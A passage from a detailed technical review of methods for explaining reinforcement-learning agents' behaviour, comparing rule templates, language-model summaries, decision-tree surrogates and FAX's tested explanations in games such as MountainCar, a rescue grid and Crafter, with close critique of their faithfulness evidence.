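The paper's replacement uses a language model only to turn the user's question into a database query that retrieves the relevant steps. A program writes the explanations, because the three language models the team tried for this left out some of the data and presented the rest with flaws. The program sorts each measurement into levels such as low, medium and high, and groups similar steps with K-means, a standard clustering method. In the main experiments, it then keeps the most common states in each group until they cover 70% of the group. If all of those states share a level on a measurement, that level becomes part of a condition, and a template joins the conditions with "or".

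Terra and colleagues then turn the text back into something that can play. For condition c and action a, the best of the weights they tried was

w(c, a) = (times c held and the agent did a) / (times c held).

In each new state, the program adds up the weights of each action's matching conditions and takes the action with the highest total. If no condition matches, it uses the nearest one. The fourth task was a simulated phone network in which the agent tilts antennas to improve the signal.

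| Rules | Same action as the agent | Score when run |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, 2 levels | 87.9% | −69.7 |
| MountainCar, 5 levels | 91.6% | −68.8 |
| MountainCar, 6 levels | 90.5% | −81.7 |
| Antennas, 2 levels, refined | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| Antennas, 6 levels, refined | 80.2% | 10.10 |

A score of −100 in MountainCar means failure, so these rules got the car up the hill at least some of the time. Adjusting the thresholds between levels improved the five-level score to about −63. The original antenna agent scored 11.08, only slightly more than the best rules. The rules performed badly on the other two tasks. The two-level CartPole rules matched 73% of the agent's recorded actions but averaged only 17 on a scale where 100 is the best result for the task. In LunarLander, the rules matched 41% of the actions and their total reward was negative. Terra and colleagues explain that a few mistakes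 in critical states can decide the outcome.

This is a much tougher test than asking readers whether an explanation sounds right, because vague or wrong conditions lower the score. But the two columns measure different things. The antenna rules that agreed with the agent more often earned less, and in MountainCar the six-level rules copied the agent better than the two-level rules but drove worse. A good score shows that the rules work for the task, but the agent may do it differently. Agreement is closer to faithfulness, but the team measured it on the same recorded steps used to produce the explanations, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well the rules would predict the agent in new states.

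### A language model writes the summary

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, gave the language model the job that Terra and colleagues did not give it. Their agents played MiniGrid, a collection of small grid puzzles with keys, doors and hazards. A rule-based captioner described each observation and action in words, and the team logged these descriptions and the rewards for 50 episodes per agent. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo the log and a description of the task, and asked it for patterns, decision-making processes and statistics. The model wrote ten summaries, and a program converted them into vectors and picked the one that ranked fifth in closeness to their average, as a compromise between generic and overly specific text. This step compares the summaries with one another but not with the log, so it would miss an error common to all ten.

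An expanded version, *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), added two agents that play the survival game Crafter, for a total of nine. Graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. The language model's summaries covered 84% of the points the students made, and the students accepted 84% of the model's points, with partial matches counting as half.

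The experts judged whether the text fit what they had seen the agent do. They gave their highest average acceptance, 93%, to the summary of a Crafter agent that chose its actions at random. The model wrote that this agent had a "poor survival strategy" and crafted without understanding the prerequisites. The agent did survive badly, but it had no strategy, and the summary would lead readers to think it was trying to survive and failing.

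Other claims were made up. The model wrote that an agent crossing a room of walls "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", which every expert rejected. Another listed claim is that an agent "jumps" a gap in lava. The paper counts the agent's perfect success rate as support, but MiniGrid has no jump action, and the agent walks through the gap. The 2025 paper prints one full summary, of an agent that finds a key and unlocks a door. The summary refers to 70 episodes, but the team logged 50, and 70 was the maximum number of steps in an episode. The model also inferred that the agent has a "limited perception range" and suggested widening its view, although this agent was trained with the wide view and could see every square in front of it. The prompt included an instruction to work out the agent's field of vision and mentioned that the agent might see only part of the grid.

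In an online study of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the text summaries to a video of key moments selected by an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS. But the text gave no significant advantage in picking out the described agent from three clips, for any of the three agents tested. For one agent, people who had read the text were more confident but not significantly more accurate. One participant had noticed the agent turning at seemingly random corners and wrote that the summary "explains why". Another believed the text had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using". The language model received only captions and rewards, so any reason it gave for a turn was a guess, as in Frogger.

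### What a fixed vocabulary leaves out

A template could not have produced most of these inventions. It cannot generate a sentence about checking adjacent tiles, for example, unless the designer wrote a predicate for that. The method can still combine its predicates wrongly, as the unvisited river states show, but anyone can compare the result with the record.

The same restriction hides whatever the designer didn't name. Suppose the frog jumps only onto logs that are drifting left, and no predicate covers direction. The record will then show it both jumping and waiting in the same abstract state. The 2022 version by Boggess and colleagues counts a state as one where the agent acts if it took the action there even once, so the answer is still "when I am at the river and a log is in reach", with no mention of direction. The conflicting actions are at least a sign that a predicate may be missing.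 In Terra and colleagues' experiments, the average number of conditions shared between actions fell from 2.9 with two levels per measurement to 0.3 with seven, which suggests that the coarse levels had hidden differences the agent responded to. There is no such sign when the unnamed feature always occurs with a named one, as the coin and the end of the level do in CoinRun.

Designers may also remove predicates on purpose. In the 2022 search-and-rescue example, a drone and a ground vehicle must work together to save the victim, so Boggess and colleagues restrict answers about the rescue to predicates about the victim, leaving out the fire and the obstacle. This makes the answers shorter and clearer. But if the robots had learned to rescue the victim only after putting out the fire, the filter would remove the one predicate that could reveal it. *SySLLM* has a similar limitation because its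 language model receives only what the captioner describes, but no template limits what the model can write.

Answers built from predicates also cover only the next action, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that they ignore the agent's goals. In their extension, the user proposes a goal, such as delivering soup in a cooking game, and the program uses the policy graph to calculate how strongly the agent's behavior points toward that goal. If much of the behavior fits no proposed goal, the user can propose another. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) applies this method to a self-driving car described by eleven features, and calls the graph a "simulacrum" of the car's behavior. Adding goals expands the vocabulary available for explanations, but people still have to supply the goals.

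A summary of this kind can support the first of the four claims, that it fits the recorded situations. It can also support the second, that it predicts the agent in states like those in the record, if someone checks it on runs that were not used to write it. The procedure does not read the network or change the state to see what the action depends on. A prediction may be enough for the fault-finding that Hayes and Shah had in mind. An operator who learns that the frog jumps at the river whether or not there is a log knows that the agent needs retraining, even without knowing what went wrong inside the network.

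## Search and rescue: a language model explains a copy of the policy

A language model that receives only a log of an agent's moves has to guess the reasons for them. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) give it more information. They train a decision tree to imitate the agent, then ask the language model to explain how the tree reached its decision. The tree is a surrogate model, so the explanation describes a copy of the policy. It may not be true of the agent, because the tree could choose the same moves by a different process.

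The main test game is set in a grid of 20 rooms after a disaster. An engineer can remove rubble and a medic can rescue victims, some of whom are hidden under the rubble. Each agent sees only the room it is in, but the two share what they have seen. The researchers wrote three policies by hand. Under Search, the agents explore every room before they remove rubble or rescue anyone. Under Rescue, they deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. Under Fixed, they ignore both and follow a set route.

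The team had tried the method on this game in two earlier papers, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) and *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023). The hand-scored results below first appeared in *Understanding Your Agent*.

### Training the copy

A decision tree picks an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state, such as whether room (2, 2) contains rubble. Each answer leads to another test or to an action. Training looks for the tree that disagrees least with the agent, which the team writes as

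π̂ = argmin over π in Π of E[L(s, a, π)], with s and a drawn from π*.

Here π* is the agent's policy, Π is the set of allowed trees, and L is a penalty for choosing something other than the agent's action a in state s.

Minimizing this average over the agent's own states is risky, because one mistake can take the tree to a state the agent never visits. The tree has learned nothing about that state, so it will probably make another mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a copy that errs with probability ε in the agent's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes in T moves. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, that is 10 mistakes, compared with the 0.1 that the error rate alone would suggest.

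Zhang and colleagues use the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first trains a copy on recordings of the agent. Then the copy plays, and the agent supplies the action it would have taken in each state the copy reached. The algorithm adds these states and actions to the data, trains a new copy on everything collected so far, and repeats. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds and data, one of the copies will have an error rate, measured in the states it visits itself, close to the lowest any allowed policy could achieve on the collected states. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which fitting a decision tree does not ordinarily involve.

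Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average, so the tree may differ from the agent in the state a user asks about. The best available tree may also be a poor copy. And the guarantee covers only actions, because the formula doesn't reward a tree for choosing "east" for the same reasons as the agent.

DAgger also needs more than a record of behavior, because someone has to put the agent in new states and see what it does. The 2025 paper describes its method as using only observed states and actions, but this better describes the first 2023 version, which trained the tree on recorded runs.

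In the rescue game, the trees chose the same action as the agent between 83% of the time (for the Search engineer) and 100% (for both Fixed agents). The rate was 78% in Pacman and 75% in BabyAI, a grid game in which the agent has to reach a red ball among other objects. The system writes an explanation only when the tree and the agent choose the same action, so a user would get no explanation for about one in six of the Search engineer's moves, or for a quarter of the moves in BabyAI.

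### An engineer moves east

To explain a move, the program follows the tree's tests from the top down to the action and turns each test into a short sentence. The language model receives this list, called the decision path, along with the action, a description of the game and three sample explanations by a human expert. One path printed in the paper has 32 lines, many of the form "engineer is not in room (3, 0)."

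The paper's central example is an engineer in room (1, 0) who moves east. A Search engineer and a Rescue engineer would both make this move and differ only on the next one, so nobody could tell from this state and action which policy the engineer is following. But each policy has its own trained tree, and the two trees reach "east" by different paths. The Search path mostly tests whether rooms have been explored, while the Rescue path includes tests for rubble. From the Search path, the language model can conclude that the engineer is exploring and ignoring rubble it knows about.

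Information from other states distinguishes the two engineers. During training, the Search engineer walked past rubble many times, so tests about rubble do little to help a tree imitate it until every room has been explored. The path condenses that history into a list short enough for a prompt. Like the Frogger rationales, the resulting explanation is based on behavior, but it draws on the agent's whole record instead of a single move and other people's remarks.

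The prompt overstates what the path shows by describing the listed features as "directly related to why the agent chose its action". They are only the features that the tree used. Zhang and colleagues had been more careful in the first 2023 paper, where they described the path as rules the agent "may have reasoned with" because the tree is only an approximation.

A path can also be hard to interpret. The printed list of 32 lines comes from a Search engineer. The expert who wrote the sample explanation didn't know which policy the engineer followed, and concluded that it was "primarily looking for rooms containing rubble". That may be right for this move, since a Search engineer moves on to rubble once it has explored everywhere. But the list includes the exploration of only one room, so a reader can't tell whether the engineer had reached that stage.

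### What the path improved

The team compared three versions of the prompt. Path included the decision path, State included a sample of the agent's past states and actions, and the third had no information about the agent's behavior beyond the current state and move. A human expert scored GPT-4's explanations in Search and Rescue, using 20 states for each figure. In long-term states the agent was still more than one move from its goal, in short-term states it was about to reach the goal, and in ambiguous states both policies would make the same move. The table shows how often the explanation named the right strategy.

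| Policy and type of state | Path | State | No representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, long-term | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Rescue, short-term | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Search, long-term | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Search, short-term | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Search, ambiguous | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

In ambiguous Search states, GPT-4 named the strategy correctly 18 times out of 20 when it was given the path and never without it. The team found that GPT-4 assumes agents in a rescue game are trying to rescue people. This also explains the 0.70 for ambiguous Rescue states in the last column, where GPT-4 had no record of the agent but its default guess was right. An evaluation that used only agents trying to rescue people would have made the uninformed explanations look fairly accurate.

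The comparison with State is not entirely fair. The tree had learned from many runs, but only five recorded moves fit into the prompt in the first 2023 paper. State prompts also gave each room as a row of ones and zeros, while Path prompts used sentences. Some of Path's advantage may come from having more data and a more readable format. A language model that could take in hundreds of recorded moves might benefit less from the tree.

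Even when given the path, GPT-4 often failed to name the specific room the agent was heading for. In ambiguous Search states, it named the right strategy 90% of the time but the right room only 35% of the time, and in long-term Search states it named the right room only 25% of the time. The paper reports that Path was the most accurate in every category except long-term Rescue, but its table has another exception in short-term Search states, where Path explanations named the right goal 70% of the time, compared with 95% for State and 90% with no representation.

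The team also asked GPT-4 to predict the agent's next action from its own explanation. In ambiguous Search states, it was right 90% of the time with the path, 5% with State and 30% with neither. In short-term Rescue states the order was reversed, with 75% for State, 65% for neither and 40% for the path. The path contains only the tests behind the current move, and an agent that is about to reach its goal will need a new path.

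For the Fixed agents, State gave the best predictions (65%, against 40% for Path), but its explanations almost never identified the strategy. GPT-4 noticed that the agents moved north and south and predicted that they would continue, but it explained the moves as rescue work. Correct predictions are therefore weak evidence that the stated reason is correct.

False statements were much rarer when GPT-4 was given the path. *Understanding Your Agent* reports rates of 0% to 15% for Path explanations, depending on the policy and type of state, and 12% to 60% for explanations with no representation. For the Fixed agents, the rate was 5% with Path, 57% with State and 30% with no representation. GPT-4 made up more with State's few examples of behavior than with none, apparently because it made bolder claims.

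In a larger comparison across all three games, GPT-4o ranked explanations from four language models by comparing them with a true explanation written by a program. Path usually came first. The clearest exception was GPT-4's explanations of Pacman, where GPT-4o most often ranked the version with no representation as the most correct (40% of the time, compared with 32% for Path).

### People predict the next move

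In the 2025 user study, 29 participants, mostly college students, watched an agent in the rescue game and predicted its next move, then read an explanation and predicted again. Nobody told them which policy the agent followed. Some explanations came from the Path or State version, some from a human expert, and some from a template that put the decision path into words.

Path explanations led to significantly better predictions than State explanations, the template or no explanation. They made the odds of a correct answer 4 to 18 times as high, but the paper's main text and appendix match these ratios to different comparisons, so the size of each effect is unclear. Path explanations did not differ significantly from the human expert's, but that test relied on only 16 cases in which just one of the two led to a correct prediction, too few to show that they are equally good.

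Participants' preferences did not match their performance. They liked Path explanations much better than the template, but not significantly better than State explanations, which had helped them less. They also preferred the human expert's explanations to Path. In interviews, some admitted that a State explanation did not match the agent's strategy, but they liked it as much or more because it could have been valid for another agent in the same situation.

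The participants also marked anything they thought was false or illogical, but their marks were not significantly related to which statements were actually false. The paper concludes that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations. However, the estimate is very imprecise. The odds ratio was 1.62, with a range of about 0.3 to 10 based on its standard error, so the study can't rule out a fair ability to spot errors. The paper's conclusion is consistent with a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, who collected 1,106 choices from 40 people. Half of the State explanations in that study contained a false fact or faulty reasoning, and people liked these no less than the others.

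Actual false statements in the explanations did not significantly worsen predictions in the 2025 study either. An explanation can give the wrong location for a victim and still correctly tell the reader that the engineer is exploring. The result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that an explanation can help its users without being accurate.

The 2023 versions let people ask follow-up questions. In one published exchange, a user asked why the medic had not considered a victim in room (2, 2). The language model replied that the observation might have missed the victim, or that the medic had not taken the victim into account, possibly because of a flaw in its decision-making. The model was speculating, because it had only the path. Ten people tried the chat in the later 2023 study and found it useful mainly when the agent was searching. Like GPT-4, they had often expected the agent to rescue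 a victim instead.

### Agents whose intentions were known

The team could score strategies and goals because they had written the policies themselves, so a program could look up what the engineer was trying to do and produce the true explanation. This is better than judging whether a reason sounds right, and it is how the team discovered that GPT-4 was treating rescue as every agent's goal.

It also makes the test easier than the problem the method is meant to solve. The paper's introduction is about agents driven by neural networks, but the scored explanations describe rules such as "explore every room, then remove rubble". A decision tree is also a set of rules, and its inputs here were the same facts that the hand-written policies used. The prompt included a sample explanation for each kind of agent the language model might have to identify (Search, Rescue and Fixed).

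A neural network trained by reward may have no strategy that fits one of these labels. It might explore in some parts of the map and rescue in others, or respond to a combination of features that has no name. The tree would still produce a path, and the language model would still describe a strategy. The high scores show that the method can recover a simple intention when the agent has one, but not how often it would attribute an intention to an agent that has none.

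Zhang and colleagues accept that nothing guarantees a match with the agent's actual decision process, but argue, much as the Frogger team did, that a rough account can still be useful. The 2025 user study supports this for predicting an agent in familiar conditions. The differences between the agent and its copy matter when someone wants to know why a network failed or what it will do when conditions change.

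### A perfect copy with different reasons

The usual measure of a surrogate is fidelity, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the agent:

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1[π̂(s) = π*(s)],

where the sum runs over the states in a test set S, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Work on surrogates for Atari games still relies on it, including *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026). The SILVER paper's human study asked people to work out the decision tree's action, so it tested whether they understood the copy, not the agent.

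Even an F of 1 does not show that the tree uses the agent's reasons. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. The original model answers yes when x₂ ≥ 0, and the surrogate answers yes when x₁ ≥ 0, so they always give the same answer but use different inputs. In the rescue game, suppose the medic stood beside a victim in every recorded run. An engineer that follows the medic and one that heads for victims would make the same moves, and a tree could imitate either with tests for victims alone.

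Lakkaraju and Bastani also showed that a surrogate can badly mislead people about the model it copies. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and a surrogate that left both out but agreed with it 98.2% of the time. Among law students shown the actual model, 9.1% said they would trust it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those shown the surrogate. The researchers designed this surrogate to mislead, but ordinary training can also pick the wrong one of two correlated features, since both lower the error equally.

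Agents with identical behavior can differ inside, too. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 neural networks on the same data to drive a simulated taxi. Using a program that checks every reachable state, they found that 82 of the networks behaved identically while completing five jobs. But these 82 differed in how sensitive they were to each input. Some responded more to the fuel level than to the taxi's east-west position, and others did the reverse. A tree trained on recordings of the five jobs would receive the same data from all 82, so its explanation could not reflect these differences.

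The differences mattered once the task changed. Gross and colleagues tested five of these networks on a task with seven jobs instead of five. One network always succeeded, one succeeded 94% of the time, one succeeded 18% of the time, and two never succeeded.

A better test of the tree would therefore alter the features on the path one at a time and check whether the tree and the agent still choose the same action. In the ambiguous example, moving all the known rubble to the engineer's west should make a Rescue engineer turn west, while a Search engineer should still go east to explore. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) uses no surrogate and instead searches the agent's own responses for the smallest change to the state that alters its action. A tester could check the tree's path against that change. If the change involves a feature that the path never mentions, the tree has missed something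 the agent depends on.

### What the language model adds

An explanation can also misdescribe the tree. Researchers have ways to measure such errors in prose written from other kinds of technical explanation. *How good is my story?* (2024) evaluates stories written from tables of SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. A language model extracts the claims from each story, and a program compares their order and direction with the table. To check the method, the researchers scrambled some tables before the stories were written, and the comparison caught every resulting error. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) found that particular input values could trigger plausible but false statements in such stories, and that a more faithful language model removed the resulting differences between social groups.

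The same comparison would work for a decision path, since each line is either true or false. A further check, adapted from *ReSS* (2026), would be to hide the features that the explanation doesn't mention and see whether the tree's decision stays the same, then hide those it does mention and see whether the decision changes. Zhang and colleagues scored the whole process from agent to explanation at once, so when an explanation named the wrong room, their scores could not show whether the error came from the tree or the language model.

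An explanation may also make claims about the game, such as that a route is safe or a move is the best available. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tested three language models on questions of this kind in seven small decision problems and checked their answers against exact ones computed from the rules. On deliberately difficult cases, the models scored 85%, 70% and 43%, while random answers scored 51%. A false claim about the game would make an explanation wrong even if the tree copied the policy perfectly.

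In the user study, the template version reported only the path through the decision tree. It contained no false statements, but it helped people less than the language model's text did, presumably because the language model's text also concluded that the engineer "is prioritizing exploration". The language model inferred that priority, since a decision tree contains only tests and actions, so comparing the sentence with the path cannot confirm it. Someone would have to place the engineer beside rubble while some rooms are still unexplored and see which it goes for. A system for the survival game Crafter also tests such claims on the agent itself.

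## Crafter: checking each claim against the agent itself

Zhang and colleagues had a language model explain a copy of the policy. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, by Jaechang Kim and colleagues, presents FAX (Faithful Agentic XAI, where XAI stands for explainable AI), which works with the agent itself. A language model drafts an explanation, then changes the state of the game and runs the agent there to test the draft's claims. The explanation is still based on behavior, because nothing reads the network's activations, but the tests can catch a false claim before it reaches the user.

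### Three agents with different goals

The tests take place in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced the game for research. Every episode has a new map. The player has to eat, drink, sleep and survive zombies and skeletons while collecting materials for tools. Players need earlier tools to collect materials for later ones. Mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, and collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which is made from wood, coal and iron with a table and a furnace.

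Anyone who knows these rules can suggest a sensible reason for almost any move, whichever agent made it. Kim and colleagues therefore trained three agents with different goals, called Diamond Seeker, Item Hoarder and Pacifist. Each is a deep Q-network, a neural network that outputs a Q-value for every action. Hafner's agents received an image of the screen, but these receive 104 named features, including the contents of the 63 squares around the agent, its inventory, its health and the achievements it has unlocked. The network has no memory of earlier moves, so its choice can depend only on these features.

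The team's benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, has 41 scenarios. Each combines an agent, a state and a user's question, such as "Why does the model craft a pickaxe instead of a sword?" or "When will the model sleep?" In one published example, two of the agents face the same state and choose the same action, although they have learned different rules. General knowledge of the game isn't enough for a user to tell how the two differ, as with the engineer who moves east in the rescue game.

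### Tools that suggest and tools that test

The language model in FAX, Qwen3-32B, receives a description of the state, the agent's action and the relative Q-values of the top actions. It can also call four tools, two of which FAX's instructions describe as noisy.

SHAP is one noisy tool. It estimates each feature's contribution by replacing some features' values with values from other recorded episodes and measuring how the network's output changes. It averages these changes over many such mixtures, some of which could never occur in the game.

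The other noisy tool summarizes the episode with HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that selected video clips for the study by Admoni and colleagues. It scores the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where the maximum and minimum are over the available actions. FAX's version reports the five most important steps of the episode. A large gap means that a bad choice would be costly there, as it might be beside lava, but it doesn't show which features the agent responded to. *I Don't Think So* (2021) adds that two agents can have similar summaries if they act alike in the important states, even when one is much better at the game overall.

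The remaining two tools run the agent. State editing changes chosen features and returns the agent's action in the new state. Counterfactual search finds a similar state in which the agent acts differently, and runs the agent to confirm the difference before accepting it. Kim and colleagues call these tools "inherently faithful" in a narrow sense, because a statement such as "after this edit, the agent moves left" reports what the agent did when it was run. They say this does not explain the network's mechanism. These tools answer only narrow questions, so FAX uses SHAP and HIGHLIGHTS to suggest claims and these two tools to test them.

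Researchers have often suggested explanations of an agent's behavior without testing them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined claims about game agents based on saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's output. They found 46 such claims in 11 papers, and only three of them had further experimental evidence.

They then edited the games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the saliency map highlighted a tunnel through the wall, which seemed to support the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. But when the team shifted the bricks and the tunnel sideways, the highlighting grew stronger or weaker depending on the tunnel's position. In the maze game Amidar, changing the displayed score made the agent play worse by varying amounts, while the saliency maps barely changed. FAX automates this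 kind of experiment and applies it to sentences.

### Testing the stone pickaxe

One of the paper's sample explanations is "The agent's next plan is mining stone, and crafting a stone pickaxe." Kim and colleagues report no test of this sentence, so the state and results below are hypothetical, but the procedure is FAX's.

Suppose the agent faces a block of stone, holds a wooden pickaxe and some wood, and chooses to mine. The language model first calls some of the tools. SHAP gives a high weight to the wooden pickaxe, and the episode summary includes a step where the agent made a tool. The language model drafts the sentence above from these results. Most Crafter players would say the same, since a stone pickaxe is the usual next tool.

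The model then splits the draft into two claims that it can test separately: that the agent will mine the stone, and that it will make a stone pickaxe once it has the materials. It reviews the evidence it already has for each. The agent's chosen action supports the first claim. The second rests on SHAP and the summary, which under the instructions are not sufficient evidence for a claim about causes.

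Next, the model plans edits that could prove the second claim wrong, using up to three tool calls per claim. It must state in advance what the agent should do if the claim is true and what result would count against it. One edit would put stone in the inventory and a table beside the agent. If the claim is true, the agent should then make the pickaxe. Continued mining would count against the claim. Another edit would give the agent a finished stone pickaxe to see whether it stops mining. This is a weaker test because the agent also needs stone for a furnace, so it might keep mining even if the claim is true.

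The second edit also creates a state that ordinary play cannot produce, because the features include achievements and the agent would hold a stone pickaxe without the achievement for making one. Its response might be weak evidence of how it normally behaves. Correcting the achievement as well would change two things at once. Atrey and colleagues call interventions "fat-hand" when they unintentionally alter other relevant parts of the game. Kim and colleagues recommend marking both these edits and impossible states as inconclusive.

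After running the agent, the model labels the claim as supported, partially supported, falsified or inconclusive, then writes the final answer. If Diamond Seeker makes the pickaxe, the sentence can stay. If Item Hoarder keeps mining when it has all the materials, the model should drop the second half or rewrite it, for example as "The agent kept mining even when it could have made a stone pickaxe."

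State editing returns only one action, and the game does not continue from there. The test can show what the agent does when it has the materials and a table, but not whether it would ever reach that state. The word "plan" also overstates what the agent does, since this agent, like the one in Frogger, stores no plans.

### Five predictions for each explanation

To score an explanation, a second copy of Qwen3-32B acts as an evaluator. It reads the explanation and writes five predictions, each consisting of a claim, an edit to the state and the action the agent should take after the edit if the claim is right. For the claim that the agent attacks zombies because its health is high, it might lower the agent's health and predict that the agent will move away. A program then runs the agent and calculates the simulation accuracy, which the paper uses as its faithfulness score:

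F = (1/5) Σ 1[π(edit(s, δᵢ)) = âᵢ].

Here s is the original state, δᵢ is the i-th edit, âᵢ is the predicted action, and the bracket equals 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The team ran each method three times on the 41 scenarios, for 615 predictions per method. Crafter has 17 actions, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time.

The table compares FAX with four baselines, and the last column gives the scores from a smaller evaluator.

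| Method | What produces the explanation | Faithfulness, Qwen3-32B | Faithfulness, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | General knowledge and a description of the game | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| FAX without verification | The first draft | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Unstructured tool use | One round of tool calls, then an answer | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| ExplainerDashboard | Tool outputs shown directly | 0.20 | 0.17 |
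| FAX | A draft revised after tests | 0.46 | 0.28 |

The evaluator also rated the explanations from 0 to 1 for fluency, relevance to the question, and informativeness. The plain language model scored 0.99 for fluency. FAX's unverified drafts scored 0.99 for both fluency and relevance, and the final versions scored slightly lower, at 0.97 and 0.98. Drafts and final versions both scored 0.90 for informativeness. These ratings gave no reason to prefer the verified explanations, even though those explanations predicted the agent more than twice as well.

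Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had found much the same in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, where language models explained their own answers. How plausible people found an explanation correlated at about 0.01 with how well it predicted the model's other answers. Noisy ratings can't account for this, since different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.39.

The plain language model had a description of Crafter in its prompt and still failed on most predictions about these three agents, which also shows how little knowing the game helps. Gross and Spieker still seem correct to argue that an explainer has to get the facts of the environment right before it can explain any policy faithfully.

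To test whether revision alone explained FAX's higher scores, Kim and colleagues took the 123 drafts from the FAX runs and had the language model reflect on each one and rewrite it, without listing claims or calling tools. The rewritten explanations scored 0.18, the same as the unrevised drafts. FAX's revisions of those drafts scored 0.40, beating the reflected versions in 34 of the 41 scenarios and losing in four. Reflection gave the model no new information about the agent. Because this comparison removed both the list of claims and the tests, it can't show how much each contributed, but it does rule out rewriting alone as the explanation. FAX used about 2.6 times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) as the version without verification.

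The same FAX explanations scored 0.46 in the main results and 0.40 here because the evaluation was run again, so gaps of a few hundredths between the baselines mean little.

The choice of evaluator matters more. With Qwen3-8B as the evaluator, FAX still came first, but its lead over ExplainerDashboard shrank from 0.26 to 0.11. The intraclass correlation between the two evaluators, a measure of their agreement, was 0.46, which the paper describes as moderate. Both evaluators come from the same model family as the explainer, so the check doesn't show how an unrelated model or a person would use the explanations.

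### Scoring well without knowing the model

Kim and colleagues also tested FAX on three standard tabular datasets, where it explained classifiers that predicted diabetes, reoffending or credit risk. The plain language model, which had no access to the classifiers, got the highest average faithfulness score, 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX. A random explanation would score about 0.5.

The likely reason is the shortcut that Poché and colleagues identified. A language model has already learned, for example, that high glucose goes with diabetes, and a classifier trained on real data will usually have learned the same thing. They also found that if the class names are hidden to prevent this shortcut, evaluations can reward explanations that merely reveal the labels.

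Kim and colleagues instead removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifier. Without the number of prior crimes, the plain language model's score on the reoffending data fell from 0.78 to around chance (0.44 in the paper's tables, 0.54 in its text). But its score on the diabetes data rose from 0.71 to 0.79 without glucose, so the evidence is mixed. The plain model's prompts also lacked the dataset description that FAX received, which may have lowered its scores.

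The three Crafter agents are a better test because their goals differ from one another and from a typical player's. This makes it harder to score well from general knowledge alone.

### Reading a score of 0.46

Kim and colleagues caution that 0.46 is not the share of true statements in FAX's explanations. A true statement can lead to a wrong prediction. For example, the agent may attack zombies because its health is high, but when an edit lowers its health, it might move up while the evaluator predicted left. A false statement can also lead to a correct prediction if the edit doesn't change the agent's action and the evaluator predicts that action.

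They also caution that each explanation faces different tests, because the evaluator derives the predictions from the explanation. A cautious explanation may therefore get easier tests than a bold one. Chen and colleagues, who also derive their tests from the explanation, address this by reporting both precision, the share of correct predictions, and generality, a measure of how varied the test cases are. They also leave out cases about which the explanation implies nothing, whereas the Crafter evaluator has to name an action every time and must guess when an explanation is vague. Kim and colleagues think this guessing partly explains ExplainerDashboard's low score.

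FAX may have a further advantage because its explanations can include the results of its own edits. If an explanation mentions that the agent still mines when its inventory is empty, the evaluator can request the same edit and predict the known result. In the tabular experiments, the team reduced the credit for predictions that copied an edit from the explanation to 0.3, but the Crafter scoring rule counts every match in full. Some of the 0.46 may therefore come from accurately reporting tests FAX had already run, which is useful to a user but easier than predicting what the agent does in new situations.

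A fairer comparison would test every explanation of an agent on the same set of states. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) comes closer to this for language models that explain their own answers. It draws its test cases from existing data and measures how much better another model predicts with an explanation than without it.

### Which inputs matter, and how

State editing can support the strongest of the four claims, that an action depends on something, without access to activations or assumptions about how the network works. If two states differ in only one feature and the agent acts differently in them, its action depends on that feature, at least in that situation.

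The reverse inference is less safe. If there are trees on both sides of the agent and an edit removes one, the agent may keep collecting wood because of the other. To catch every case involving two features, a tester would have to consider 5,356 pairs, but FAX allows three tool calls per claim. Kim and colleagues therefore warn that "verified" applies to particular claims in particular states and does not guarantee that the explanation holds generally.

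Even a complete set of state edits would not show how the network computes its choices. Two networks could choose the same action in every possible state but compute it differently. One might combine the zombie's distance and the agent's health into a single activation that represents danger, which later layers use to choose between fighting and fleeing. The other might have no such activation and instead add up many small contributions from individual squares. State editing would produce the same results for both, so "it fled because the zombie was close and its health was low" could be correct about the inputs of each. "It fled because it judged the situation dangerous" might describe a real step only in the first network.

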